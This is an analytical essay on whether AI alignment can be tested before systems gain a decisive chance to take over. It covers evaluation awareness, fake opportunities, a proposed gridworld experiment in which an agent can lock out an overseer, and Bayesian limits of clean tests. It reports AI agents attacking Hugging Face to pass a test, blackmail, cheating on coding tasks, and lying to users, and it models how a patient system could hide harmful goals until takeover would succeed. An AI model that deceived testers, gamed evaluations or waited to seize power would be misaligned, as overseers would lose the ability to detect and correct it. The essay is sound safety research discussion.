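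Developers want to know how an AI will behave on dangerous inputs, but their evidence has to come from safe ones. If the AI takes control during a trial on a dangerous input, they can't correct the mistake and try again. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

He doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one, and engineers managed the moon landing on the first try that mattered. An AI also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, and there may be few of those.

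AI is harder to test than these examples for several reasons. People may misjudge an AI's behaviour even on safe inputs, and they understand little of what happens inside it. Fewer inputs are safe as the AI becomes more capable. For instance, a system that is good enough at hacking is dangerous to run on most existing computer security, so testers can no longer use some situations that they could use with its predecessors. Researchers who work with small agents don't have this problem, because they can always generate more levels.

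Carlsmith proposes that developers get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, make sure that it isn't faking, and then rule out any other reason why its behaviour might change on dangerous inputs. A2 is a failure of the second step. Alice's assistant lied to her during the pandemic, but it had not faked its good behaviour in training, so its lie is a failure of the last step. The experiments on small agents are most useful for this last step, because researchers can study how learned behaviour carries over to new situations in an agent that can't deceive anyone.

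### The gap between before and after

Barnett and colleagues quote a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI divide AI development into two periods separated by a gap. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, a superintelligence must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it.

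A comment in the LessWrong discussion *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces a longer version of the argument from the book's online supplement. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who is considering making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country, and who first tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob's good conduct there would prove little, because the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which is a very different option from abusing mock power in front of people who can stop him.

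Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes by degrees. For example, they say that nobody could easily switch off Microsoft, but Microsoft could not easily take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle range, where a system can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and they expect people to observe and correct problems there. They compare this to genetic engineering for intelligence, which might eventually produce people who could defeat everyone else, but only after many intermediate generations to learn from. They say this process already works for AI, and that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

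Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about speed with an analogy: if people tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, it wouldn't matter much whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because the adults would roast their keepers either way. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether they would be easier to make safe if they grew slowly.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion adapts the Bob example to make a similar case. Many Bobs would start as interns, then manage teams, and perhaps later run a town and then a province. For the worst outcome to come as a surprise, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The participant thinks it more likely that people would see failures of growing size and, if things ended badly, would have had many chances and missed them all. Another participant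 replies that however many failures people catch and fix, the final test of their methods comes only when an AI really can take over, and nobody can repeat that test.

### Does a graded series remove the last step?

If any AI ever has an option to take over that would work, some system will be the first to have it, and no earlier system will have shown what happens then. Testing a series of systems with gradually better options can't close this gap, but it narrows it, because the system just before the first will have had an option that nearly worked. The dispute is therefore about whether behaviour changes gradually along the series or abruptly at the end.

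There is no particular reason to expect a system like the CoinRun agent or Alice's assistant to change its behavior suddenly at the point where takeover becomes possible. Such a system acts on its proxy goal whenever that goal and the intended one call for different actions, so some of the failures should occur where the stakes are low. Barnett and colleagues' argument is strong for these systems.

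It is weaker for a system that weighs its chances. Suppose that a successful takeover is worth G to the system, that a failed attempt costs it C, and that behaving well is worth 0. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worthwhile when

pG > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (G + C)

If failing at misbehaviour is nine times as bad for the system as succeeding is good, the system behaves perfectly until its chance of success passes 90%. Observers who saw good behaviour at 10%, 50% and 80% would have no warning that the system would misbehave at 95%.

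The same formula shows when a series would give a warning. If a system values success nine times as much as it wants to avoid failure, it makes its attempt once its chance of success reaches 10%, when it will probably fail. A participant in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests why some systems might try this early. An AI that expects stronger AIs to replace it may decide that its chances will never be better. A system that overestimates its chances would also reveal itself early. So a graded series is good at exposing impatient or overconfident systems, and worst at exposing patient ones that judge their chances accurately. A system loses least by waiting if its successors will share its goals, which is why the participants argue about whether one generation of models would lie in wait on behalf of a later one.

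The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face took a limited opportunity instead of waiting for a decisive one, and people discovered the attack, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs, so an intermediate failure doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from it in time. Fixing one failure may also leave the next in place, as it did in the calendar-year experiment, though Barzdukas and colleagues had built that model to behave that way.

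Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides. He counts each later move to new dangerous inputs as a separate "try", but thinks that success on the first is meaningful evidence that the method works, and that a trustworthy AI could then help with the next. He would also have developers make a system more capable while all its options are still safe, test it thoroughly, and only then give it more options. By analogy, he argues that it is easier to predict what a nice person will do when given the chance to rob you than what they will do if they are first given an intelligence-enhancing drug.

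In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith argues that anyone who treats a model's bad behaviour in an unfamiliar situation as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat good behaviour in such situations as evidence that it is easier. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to refuse power.

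### Simulated opportunities

Testers could try to make an AI believe that it has a dangerous option when it doesn't, which Carlsmith calls a "fake rogue option". If this worked in general, it would go a long way towards solving the problem, because developers could see how an AI responds to a dangerous option without facing the danger. He doesn't think they can count on it, since an AI smarter than its testers may recognise the fake and wait for a real option.

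Some situations are also much harder to fake than to check. Carlsmith mentions that an AI might one day encounter the factoring of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has found. A tester would have to produce the factors to convince an AI that someone had found them, while the AI would only have to multiply them to check.

Even much simpler simulations give weaker evidence when a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Barzdukas and colleagues say there is extensive evidence that frontier models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. They also cite recent work in which models reasoned about whether they were being trained or tested, and about which behaviour the likely grading system would score best.

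This awareness can bias a test in either direction. A model may behave better than it would in real use if it is trying to pass, or worse if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that such awareness could have affected its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Astra attacked simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, and this rate could therefore be higher or lower than its rate against real ones.

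A general figure for evaluation awareness would not measure how well a model recognises a staged decisive option, which is probably easier to spot than an ordinary coding test. Since no AI has had a real decisive option, a model that seems to have one has good reason to suspect a test, even if the simulation is flawless. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the option is real and a 95% chance that a real attempt would succeed. It would then put its overall chance of success at 9.5%, which is too low for even the bold system in the earlier example to act, so it would behave well. The same suspicion might restrain it when a real option arrived, but only if it still couldn't tell real options from staged ones.

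Carlsmith suggests that instead of building elaborate fakes, developers might use tools that directly change an AI's picture of the world, which would be more like inducing a convincing hallucination. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar idea in their online supplement, but object that researchers would have to rely on an untested theory of how the AI thinks to link the state they induce in the laboratory to the state of an AI with a real option. Another proposal is to read a model's internals to find out what it intends.

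### Small real opportunities

Testers could avoid the problem of fakes by giving an AI real but limited options. For example, it might be able to take extra computing time, skip a check on its work or open a file that it should leave alone, in a setting where the developers could repair any damage.

The result is informative if the AI takes the opportunity. If it declines, it may be behaving as intended, or it may be a patient system for which a little computing time isn't worth the risk of exposure. A larger opportunity would tempt more of the patient systems, but would also bring the test closer to a dangerous input. Carlsmith mentions that the result could be made less ambiguous by changing a scheming system's incentives so that revealing itself becomes the rational choice. This would work only on a system that believed the offer.

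### Withholding a class of options from a small agent

A small agent is enough to test whether good behaviour with familiar options carries over to a new kind of option. Researchers could withhold one kind of option during training and introduce it later, when the worst outcome would be a low score in a game.

Carlsmith comes close to this in a thought experiment. Throughout training, an AI has access to a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with many tasks, and its developers train it not to press the button. It never meets a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Carlsmith asks whether it will press the button when it first meets one. He thinks that developers could probably prevent this, provided that the AI isn't faking, and could check their method beforehand by leaving fans of other teams out of training and then testing the AI on them. He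 acknowledges that the move to dangerous inputs may be less like the other changes that developers can study. In his example the button is always there and only the people the AI meets change, so the example doesn't show what an AI would do with a new kind of option.

A gridworld version that withholds the option itself could work as follows. The agent earns one point for each coin it collects, and levers on the board close doors. Training uses three kinds of level:

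- A monster chases the agent, which can pull a lever to shut the monster out. This teaches the agent what levers do.
- An inspector takes away a few of the agent's coins. A lever can shut the inspector out, but the reward function deducts 50 points for shutting out any overseer, which is more than all the coins in a level are worth.
- A guard arrives after 50 steps and ends the episode. No lever controls the guard's door.

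At test time, the researchers add a lever to the guard's door without further training. Pulling the lever gives the agent 150 more steps to collect coins. The 50-point penalty still applies, so the reward is correct, but the agent has never been able to avoid being stopped and has never been penalized for avoiding it. Two goals fit its training equally well: "collect coins and leave overseers alone" and "collect coins and leave the inspector alone".

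The experiment needs two comparisons. One would make the lever invisible, like the invisible coin in CoinRun, to measure how often agents hit it by accident. The other would train a second group of agents with no penalty for shutting out the inspector. These agents should tend to shut out the guard too, so if they don't use the new lever, they probably can't tell what it does.

| Agents trained with the penalty | Agents trained without it | What the result would show |
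|---|---|---|
| Pull the guard's lever | Pull it | Restraint towards the inspector did not carry over to the withheld option |
| Leave it alone | Pull it | Restraint carried over to a kind of option that the agent had never had |
| Leave it alone | Leave it alone | Nothing about goals, because the agents may not understand the lever |
| Some pull it and some don't | Pull it | Training left the choice partly to chance, so testing one agent says little about another |

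The first result would be goal misgeneralization over a whole class of options. It would show that the feared failure with decisive options can happen, though the penalised agents would have had only one example from which to learn about overseers. Researchers could therefore add more kinds of overseer to the training levels and see how many it takes before agents leave the guard alone. If no number were enough, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view. If two or three were enough, that would be evidence that training on small options can teach restraint about larger ones.

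The experiment could also test the dispute over graded series. Researchers would let the agent shut out guards to gain 10, 20 or 50 extra steps, penalise it each time, and use the results to forecast its behaviour when it could gain 1,000. If the forecast held for the small gains but failed for the largest, that would be a harmless example of the jump that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. This version would need an agent that plans ahead, because one that only reacts to the screen may not respond to the size of the gain.

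No one seems to have published an experiment that tests a model on a way to escape oversight that was missing from its training. Brown and Young did test their maze agents on colours and shapes they had not seen in training, and Barzdukas and colleagues tested their models on labels left out of reinforcement learning.

A gridworld agent would not know that anyone was withholding an option from it, so the experiment would test for latent goals but not for the agent's deceit. To test for deceit as well, researchers could repeat the experiment as a text game with a small language model and tell some copies during training that the guard's door might one day have a lever. If those copies behaved as well as the others in training but pulled the lever more often at test, that would be some evidence that they had behaved well while waiting for the lever.

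## Does the claim about frontier systems become unfalsifiable?

Researchers can repeatedly test what a gridworld agent does with a lever it lacked in training, but nobody can observe what an AI does with a decisive option until some AI has one. Critics say this makes the worry about hidden goals untestable. They have a good case against one form of the worry. Some other forms make predictions that could fail, and for the rest, basic probability theory shows how much evidence a test can provide.

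### The charge

Barnett and colleagues criticize the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have preferences alien to ours and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for evidence supporting the theory, and say it would be unreasonable to ask them to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. They call a theory of how neural networks learn "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs and none that anyone can test on earlier systems.

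Their main complaint is that the theory's defenders discount good behaviour. Millions of people use AIs every day, in situations that never appeared in training and often with new tools, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies trained the models repeatedly until they sounded friendly, and that many different goals could make an AI act nicely in some situations.

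Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody. If a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, the motive could be generosity or a plot to poison everyone, and one could even claim that most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous. Without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning hypothesis is still implausible.

Barnett and colleagues also argue from the theory's history that it only explains data after the fact. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about alignment long before language models existed, and they did not predict that systems with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly. When this happened, they said that their theory had always been compatible with it.

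These complaints conflict if they concern the same theory, because everyday experience with AI can't count against a theory that predicts nothing about present systems. The best way to reconcile them is to suppose that the theory, read naturally, predicts plots that nobody has found, and that its defenders then retreat to a version that predicts nothing. Whether they do retreat depends on what they said before the results came in.

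### The replies

A writer who signs as S.K. answered the essay line by line. S.K. points out that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that tried would gain nothing. The patient system in the last section follows the same reasoning and waits until its chance of success is high enough. This reasoning explains why nobody has seen a takeover attempt, so the absence of attempts supports neither side. It doesn't explain an absence of smaller misconduct, which could benefit a system now.

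Barnett and colleagues also examined six cases that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They found all six more consistent with human drives. S.K. replies that at least one quirk, the fascination with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed, is alien. S.K. adds that human drives would not be reassuring anyway, given what people did under the Nazis. Nick Laing, commenting on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, rejects their statement that the book offers no meaningful evidence. He calls the evidence "weak-ish" but meaningful.

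Another commenter there argues that, for now, people have to reason beyond what they can observe, because some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter complains that when researchers do produce such behaviour, others dismiss the demonstration as a toy, although it was only meant to show that the behaviour was plausible. This is a fair defence of CoinRun. But the arguments about more capable systems depend on premises that include claims about how training shapes goals, and experiments can check those claims.

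Yudkowsky's *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, from early 2024, is the most developed reply, though it predates the essay. It imagines a spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. The spokesperson urges the audience to ignore theories and look at the fact that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144% of it. An epistemologist answers that predicting future payments from past ones also takes a theory. The manager may be honest or scheming, but nobody has observed which, and a schemer would also have good reason to pay the early investors.

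In both the cookie and Ponzi scheme examples, a friendly act fits an innocent explanation and a malicious one, so the conclusion depends mostly on how likely malice was beforehand. Suppose one coworker in a million is a poisoner, a poisoner is certain to bring cookies, and an innocent coworker brings them one day in a hundred. Seeing the cookies multiplies the odds of a plot by 100, but they are still only about one in ten thousand. Many funds that promise 20% a year are frauds, so the probability of malice is much higher from the start. The two sides disagree about which case an advanced AI resembles, and there are no past superintelligences to use as evidence.

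### Popper's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" meets this standard because a single black swan would refute it, although no number of white swans could prove it. "There is a black swan somewhere" does not meet the standard. Finding one would prove it, but a failed search can't refute it because there is always somewhere else to look.

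Langosco and colleagues confirmed with CoinRun that some systems misgeneralize their goals, and no number of well-behaved systems could refute that claim. A more specific claim, that systems trained in a certain way learn proxy X, could be refuted by training another system that way and finding that it has learned something else.

Popper used falsifiability to distinguish science from other kinds of thinking, and he did not think that unfalsifiable statements were false or meaningless. Yudkowsky makes a related point with a coin. Suppose one person says that the coin is fair and another says that it always lands heads. If the coin is fair, the next flip has a 50% chance of refuting the second claim, but neither result can refute the first. A claim that is easier to refute is more convenient for researchers, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

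Falsifiability is also hard to apply to claims about probability. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, so no sequence strictly contradicts the claim that it is fair. Scientists therefore agree in advance on how improbable a result must be before they reject the claim. Most interesting claims about goal misgeneralization need such a rule. Even the claim that agents trained to reach a white line do not end up preferring gems is strictly false, because one agent in 512 did.

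When a model behaves well in a test, someone who predicted misbehaviour can always say that it did so because it recognised the test. Popper objected to defending a theory this way when the defence made the theory harder to test. But this explanation can be tested separately, by checking whether the model can distinguish tests from real use and whether its behaviour changes when it can't.

### What would count against each claim

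People in this debate often defend one claim with evidence for another. The table separates five of them.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization can happen | No amount of good behaviour. Its support would weaken if the known cases turned out to be capability failures |
| A given kind of training produces a given proxy | New systems trained that way that pursue something else |
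| It happens at a given rate | A random sample of tests with far more or far fewer failures than that rate implies |
| It becomes more common with scale | A falling failure rate in larger models trained on the same ambiguous task |
| A system will act badly only when it has a decisive option | No good behaviour before then. Misconduct with smaller options would contradict the word "only" |

The experiments on small agents have settled the existence claim for those agents, but nobody has confirmed it for a frontier model.

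Both sides make refutable claims about which goals training produces. Brown and Young's forecasts for their maze agents could have turned out wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict". Each successful forecast of a learned goal is evidence against that claim, though a forecast about mazes is only weak evidence. Barnett and colleagues hold the opposite view, that "You do get what you train for". They say that someone raised in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will reliably come to agree. Their claim is already false as a general rule, because Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agent for getting coins and it learned to move right. S.K. objects that the claim fails for people as well, because many cultures condemn extramarital sex without preventing it.

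A test can nearly refute a claimed failure rate if the rate is high enough. Finding no failures in 100 randomly chosen changes, as in the earlier example, would count heavily against a claimed rate of 10% but hardly at all against one of 1%. A defender can therefore lower the claimed rate from 10% to 1%, which is a legitimate response to the evidence if they admit that their claim is now weaker.

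The claim about scale needs to state in advance which way the failure rate will move and over what range of model sizes. If the rate fell steadily from small models to the largest ones available, someone could still predict that it would rise again in even larger models, but that would be a new claim and would need its own reason.

The charge of unfalsifiability is strongest against the last claim in the table, which predicts good behaviour in every situation that anyone can safely observe. Oddly, this means that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, the attack was evidence that those particular models were not waiting for a decisive option. The attack is bad news about the models, but it is a different problem from the one the claim describes.

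Indirect evidence can still bear on the claim. Researchers might find a representation of the hidden goal inside a model, or find that a model's restraint towards familiar kinds of overseer reliably carries over to withheld options. Either result should change how likely people think the claim is, though neither would settle it.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly distinguishes estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, often called P(doom), from the narrower claims that safety researchers test. Someone who puts P(doom) at 30% can say, if AI goes well, that this was the 70% outcome. But a claim that a particular training method produces deceptive behaviour, or that models which pass a safety evaluation will behave differently when conditions change, can turn out to be wrong.

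### What a clean test is worth

Suppose that the chance that a system has a harmful latent goal is 20% before testing. A system with such a goal passes a certain test 60% of the time, and a system without one passes 95% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the structure is general. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a harmful goal after a pass is

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.88 ≈ 14%

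After a failure it is

(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.12 ≈ 67%

Suppose that a system with a harmful goal can recognise the test, and so also passes 95% of the time. The probability that the system has a harmful goal then stays at 20% whether it passes or fails, because both types of system pass equally often. Someone who dismisses every pass for this reason has to dismiss every failure too.

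Whatever the exact probabilities, a failure is evidence for a harmful goal only if systems with that goal fail more often than systems without it. Systems with the goal then pass less often, so a pass is evidence against it. Probability, as well as fairness, therefore requires people who count bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations to count good behaviour there too, as Carlsmith demands.

But passing and failing the test don't have to be equally strong evidence. For example, a system with a harmful goal might pass 95% of the time by recognising the test, while a harmless one might pass 99.9% of the time.

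| Chance of passing with a harmful goal | Chance of passing without one | Probability of a harmful goal after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 14% | 67% |
| 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 19% | 93% |

The bottom row is the best defence of Yudkowsky and Soares. They can, without contradiction, treat friendly conversation as very weak evidence and blackmail as very strong evidence. But this defence works only if harmless models almost never fail. If a model would sometimes copy human misconduct whatever its goals were, its failures would be much weaker evidence about those goals.

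A successful prediction is also weak evidence for a theory if rival theories made it too. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues gives an example from 1998, when researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Reinforcement learning researchers therefore knew before MIRI existed that agents exploit badly designed rewards. When a language model does the same, this supports Yudkowsky's theory no more than it supports the standard view in the field.

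Long periods without an event need the same treatment. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that people should be more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe because no AI that keeps improving itself has appeared in the sixty years since I. J. Good described one in 1965. How much more sceptical depends on how strongly the theory predicted such a machine by now. For most of those years, computers were far too weak for anyone to expect one, so its absence then is almost no evidence against a near-term catastrophe. Its absence in recent years is stronger evidence, but would stop counting if such a machine appeared.

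### Repeated tests

A single pass is rarely conclusive, so developers run many tests. If the tests were independent, each pass in the original example would multiply the odds of a harmful goal by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and five passes would reduce the probability from 20% to about 2.5%. But tests of the same system are not independent, because a system that recognised the first test will probably recognise the next one.

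Suppose instead that the 20% chance of a harmful goal has two parts. In 15%, the system can't recognise tests and passes each one 60% of the time. In the other 5%, it can recognise them, so it passes each one 95% of the time, as a harmless system does.

| Clean tests in a row | Probability of a harmful goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 6.0% |
| No limit | 5.9% |

Passing more tests gradually rules out the systems that can't hide, but the probability that the system is harmful never falls below 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. Before testing, the system was 16 times as likely to be harmless as to be a successful hider, and it still is after passing a thousand tests. So the worry is partly testable, and the untestable part concerns systems that can recognise every test. Developers could reduce that part only by finding out whether the system can recognise tests, or by using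 evidence other than its behaviour.

Researchers can measure the pass rates instead of guessing them. They can build model organisms with a known hidden policy, as Barzdukas and colleagues did, mix them with ordinary models, and count how many of each type a test flags. This would not show that models that develop harmful goals by themselves are equally easy to catch.

The 20% has no such source, and Cosmos Institute objects to numbers of this kind. It notes that published estimates of P(doom) run from 0% to 99%, that there is no record of similar events to correct them, and that forecasters with good records on elections have not shown any skill at predicting something unprecedented. One reader answered that someone who has never seen a 1,500-sided die can still work out that each side has a 1 in 1,500 chance. Another reply was that a die with so many sides might behave like a sphere. Both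 replies are reasonable, because a good model can supply a probability without any past cases, but only if it is right about the object. Nobody has a comparably reliable model of how training produces goals.

People who disagree about the starting probability can still use the calculation. Someone who begins at 1% moves to about 0.6% after a pass in the original example and to about 7.5% after a failure. Everyone should multiply their odds by the same factor for a given result, as long as they agree about how often each type of system passes.

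### Unscientific or merely uncertain?

The claim that a system would act badly only with a decisive option is untestable for now, and so is its denial. The prediction that a system which behaved well with every smaller option will also behave well with a decisive one goes just as far beyond what anyone has observed. The reassuring claim does better by Popper's criterion, since a single takeover would refute it. But this is little use, because people could not learn from the refutation and try again.

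The last step is therefore more accurately called uncertain than unscientific, provided that its defenders treat it as uncertain. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, says that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Yudkowsky told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI, which Kraus considers premature. Kraus also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory. Uncertainty about the last step does not support an estimate near 100% or near zero.

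Who bears the burden of proof is a separate question, and people tend to answer it with a convenient default. Sceptics say that engineers have made other technologies safe by trial and error, so anyone who expects this one to be different must show why. People who worry about AI say that building something more powerful than all of humanity is obviously dangerous, so its builders must show that it is safe. Neither default helps much with a particular decision, because the evidence a decision requires depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong.

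Suppose giving a system a new power brings a benefit of 1 if the system is safe and a loss of K if it has a harmful goal. Granting the power is worthwhile only if the probability of a harmful goal is below 1/(1 + K). For an ordinary assistant whose mistakes do about as much harm as its help does good, K is 1 and the threshold is 50%, so a single clean test in the example above would be more than enough. S.K. says a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia would be a bad bet, which implies a K above 4. If K were 99, the threshold would be 1%, and none of the numbers of clean tests in the table would be enough to get below it.

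A developer who wants to give an AI a decisive option therefore has a heavy burden of proof, even if nobody has shown that the system probably has a harmful goal. Good behaviour in tests that the AI can recognise as tests can't meet that burden. Critics of present chatbots have an ordinary burden of proof, since people can usually notice and correct the harm a chatbot does.

The same formula can be abused, because with a large enough K, any probability above zero would justify any precaution. Cosmos Institute warns that tiny probabilities multiplied by human extinction can dominate every other consideration. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence, and if their estimate is much too high, people would lose the benefits of that research for little gain in safety. So they too need evidence in proportion to what they ask for.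 They can point out that countries could end a halt later, whereas nobody could reverse a takeover, which is a good argument for accepting weaker evidence for a temporary halt than for a permanent one.

Cosmos Institute recommends measures that don't depend on a single overall probability, such as cheap and reversible interventions, limits on observable harms, and milestones that a project must reach before it receives more funding. Milestones would also address the complaint that defenders of the claim explain results only afterwards. Before a test, the people who expect a hidden goal would write down how often they think a system with one would pass, and the people who don't would do the same for a system without one. If the two numbers matched, both sides would know in advance that the result could not support either of them.
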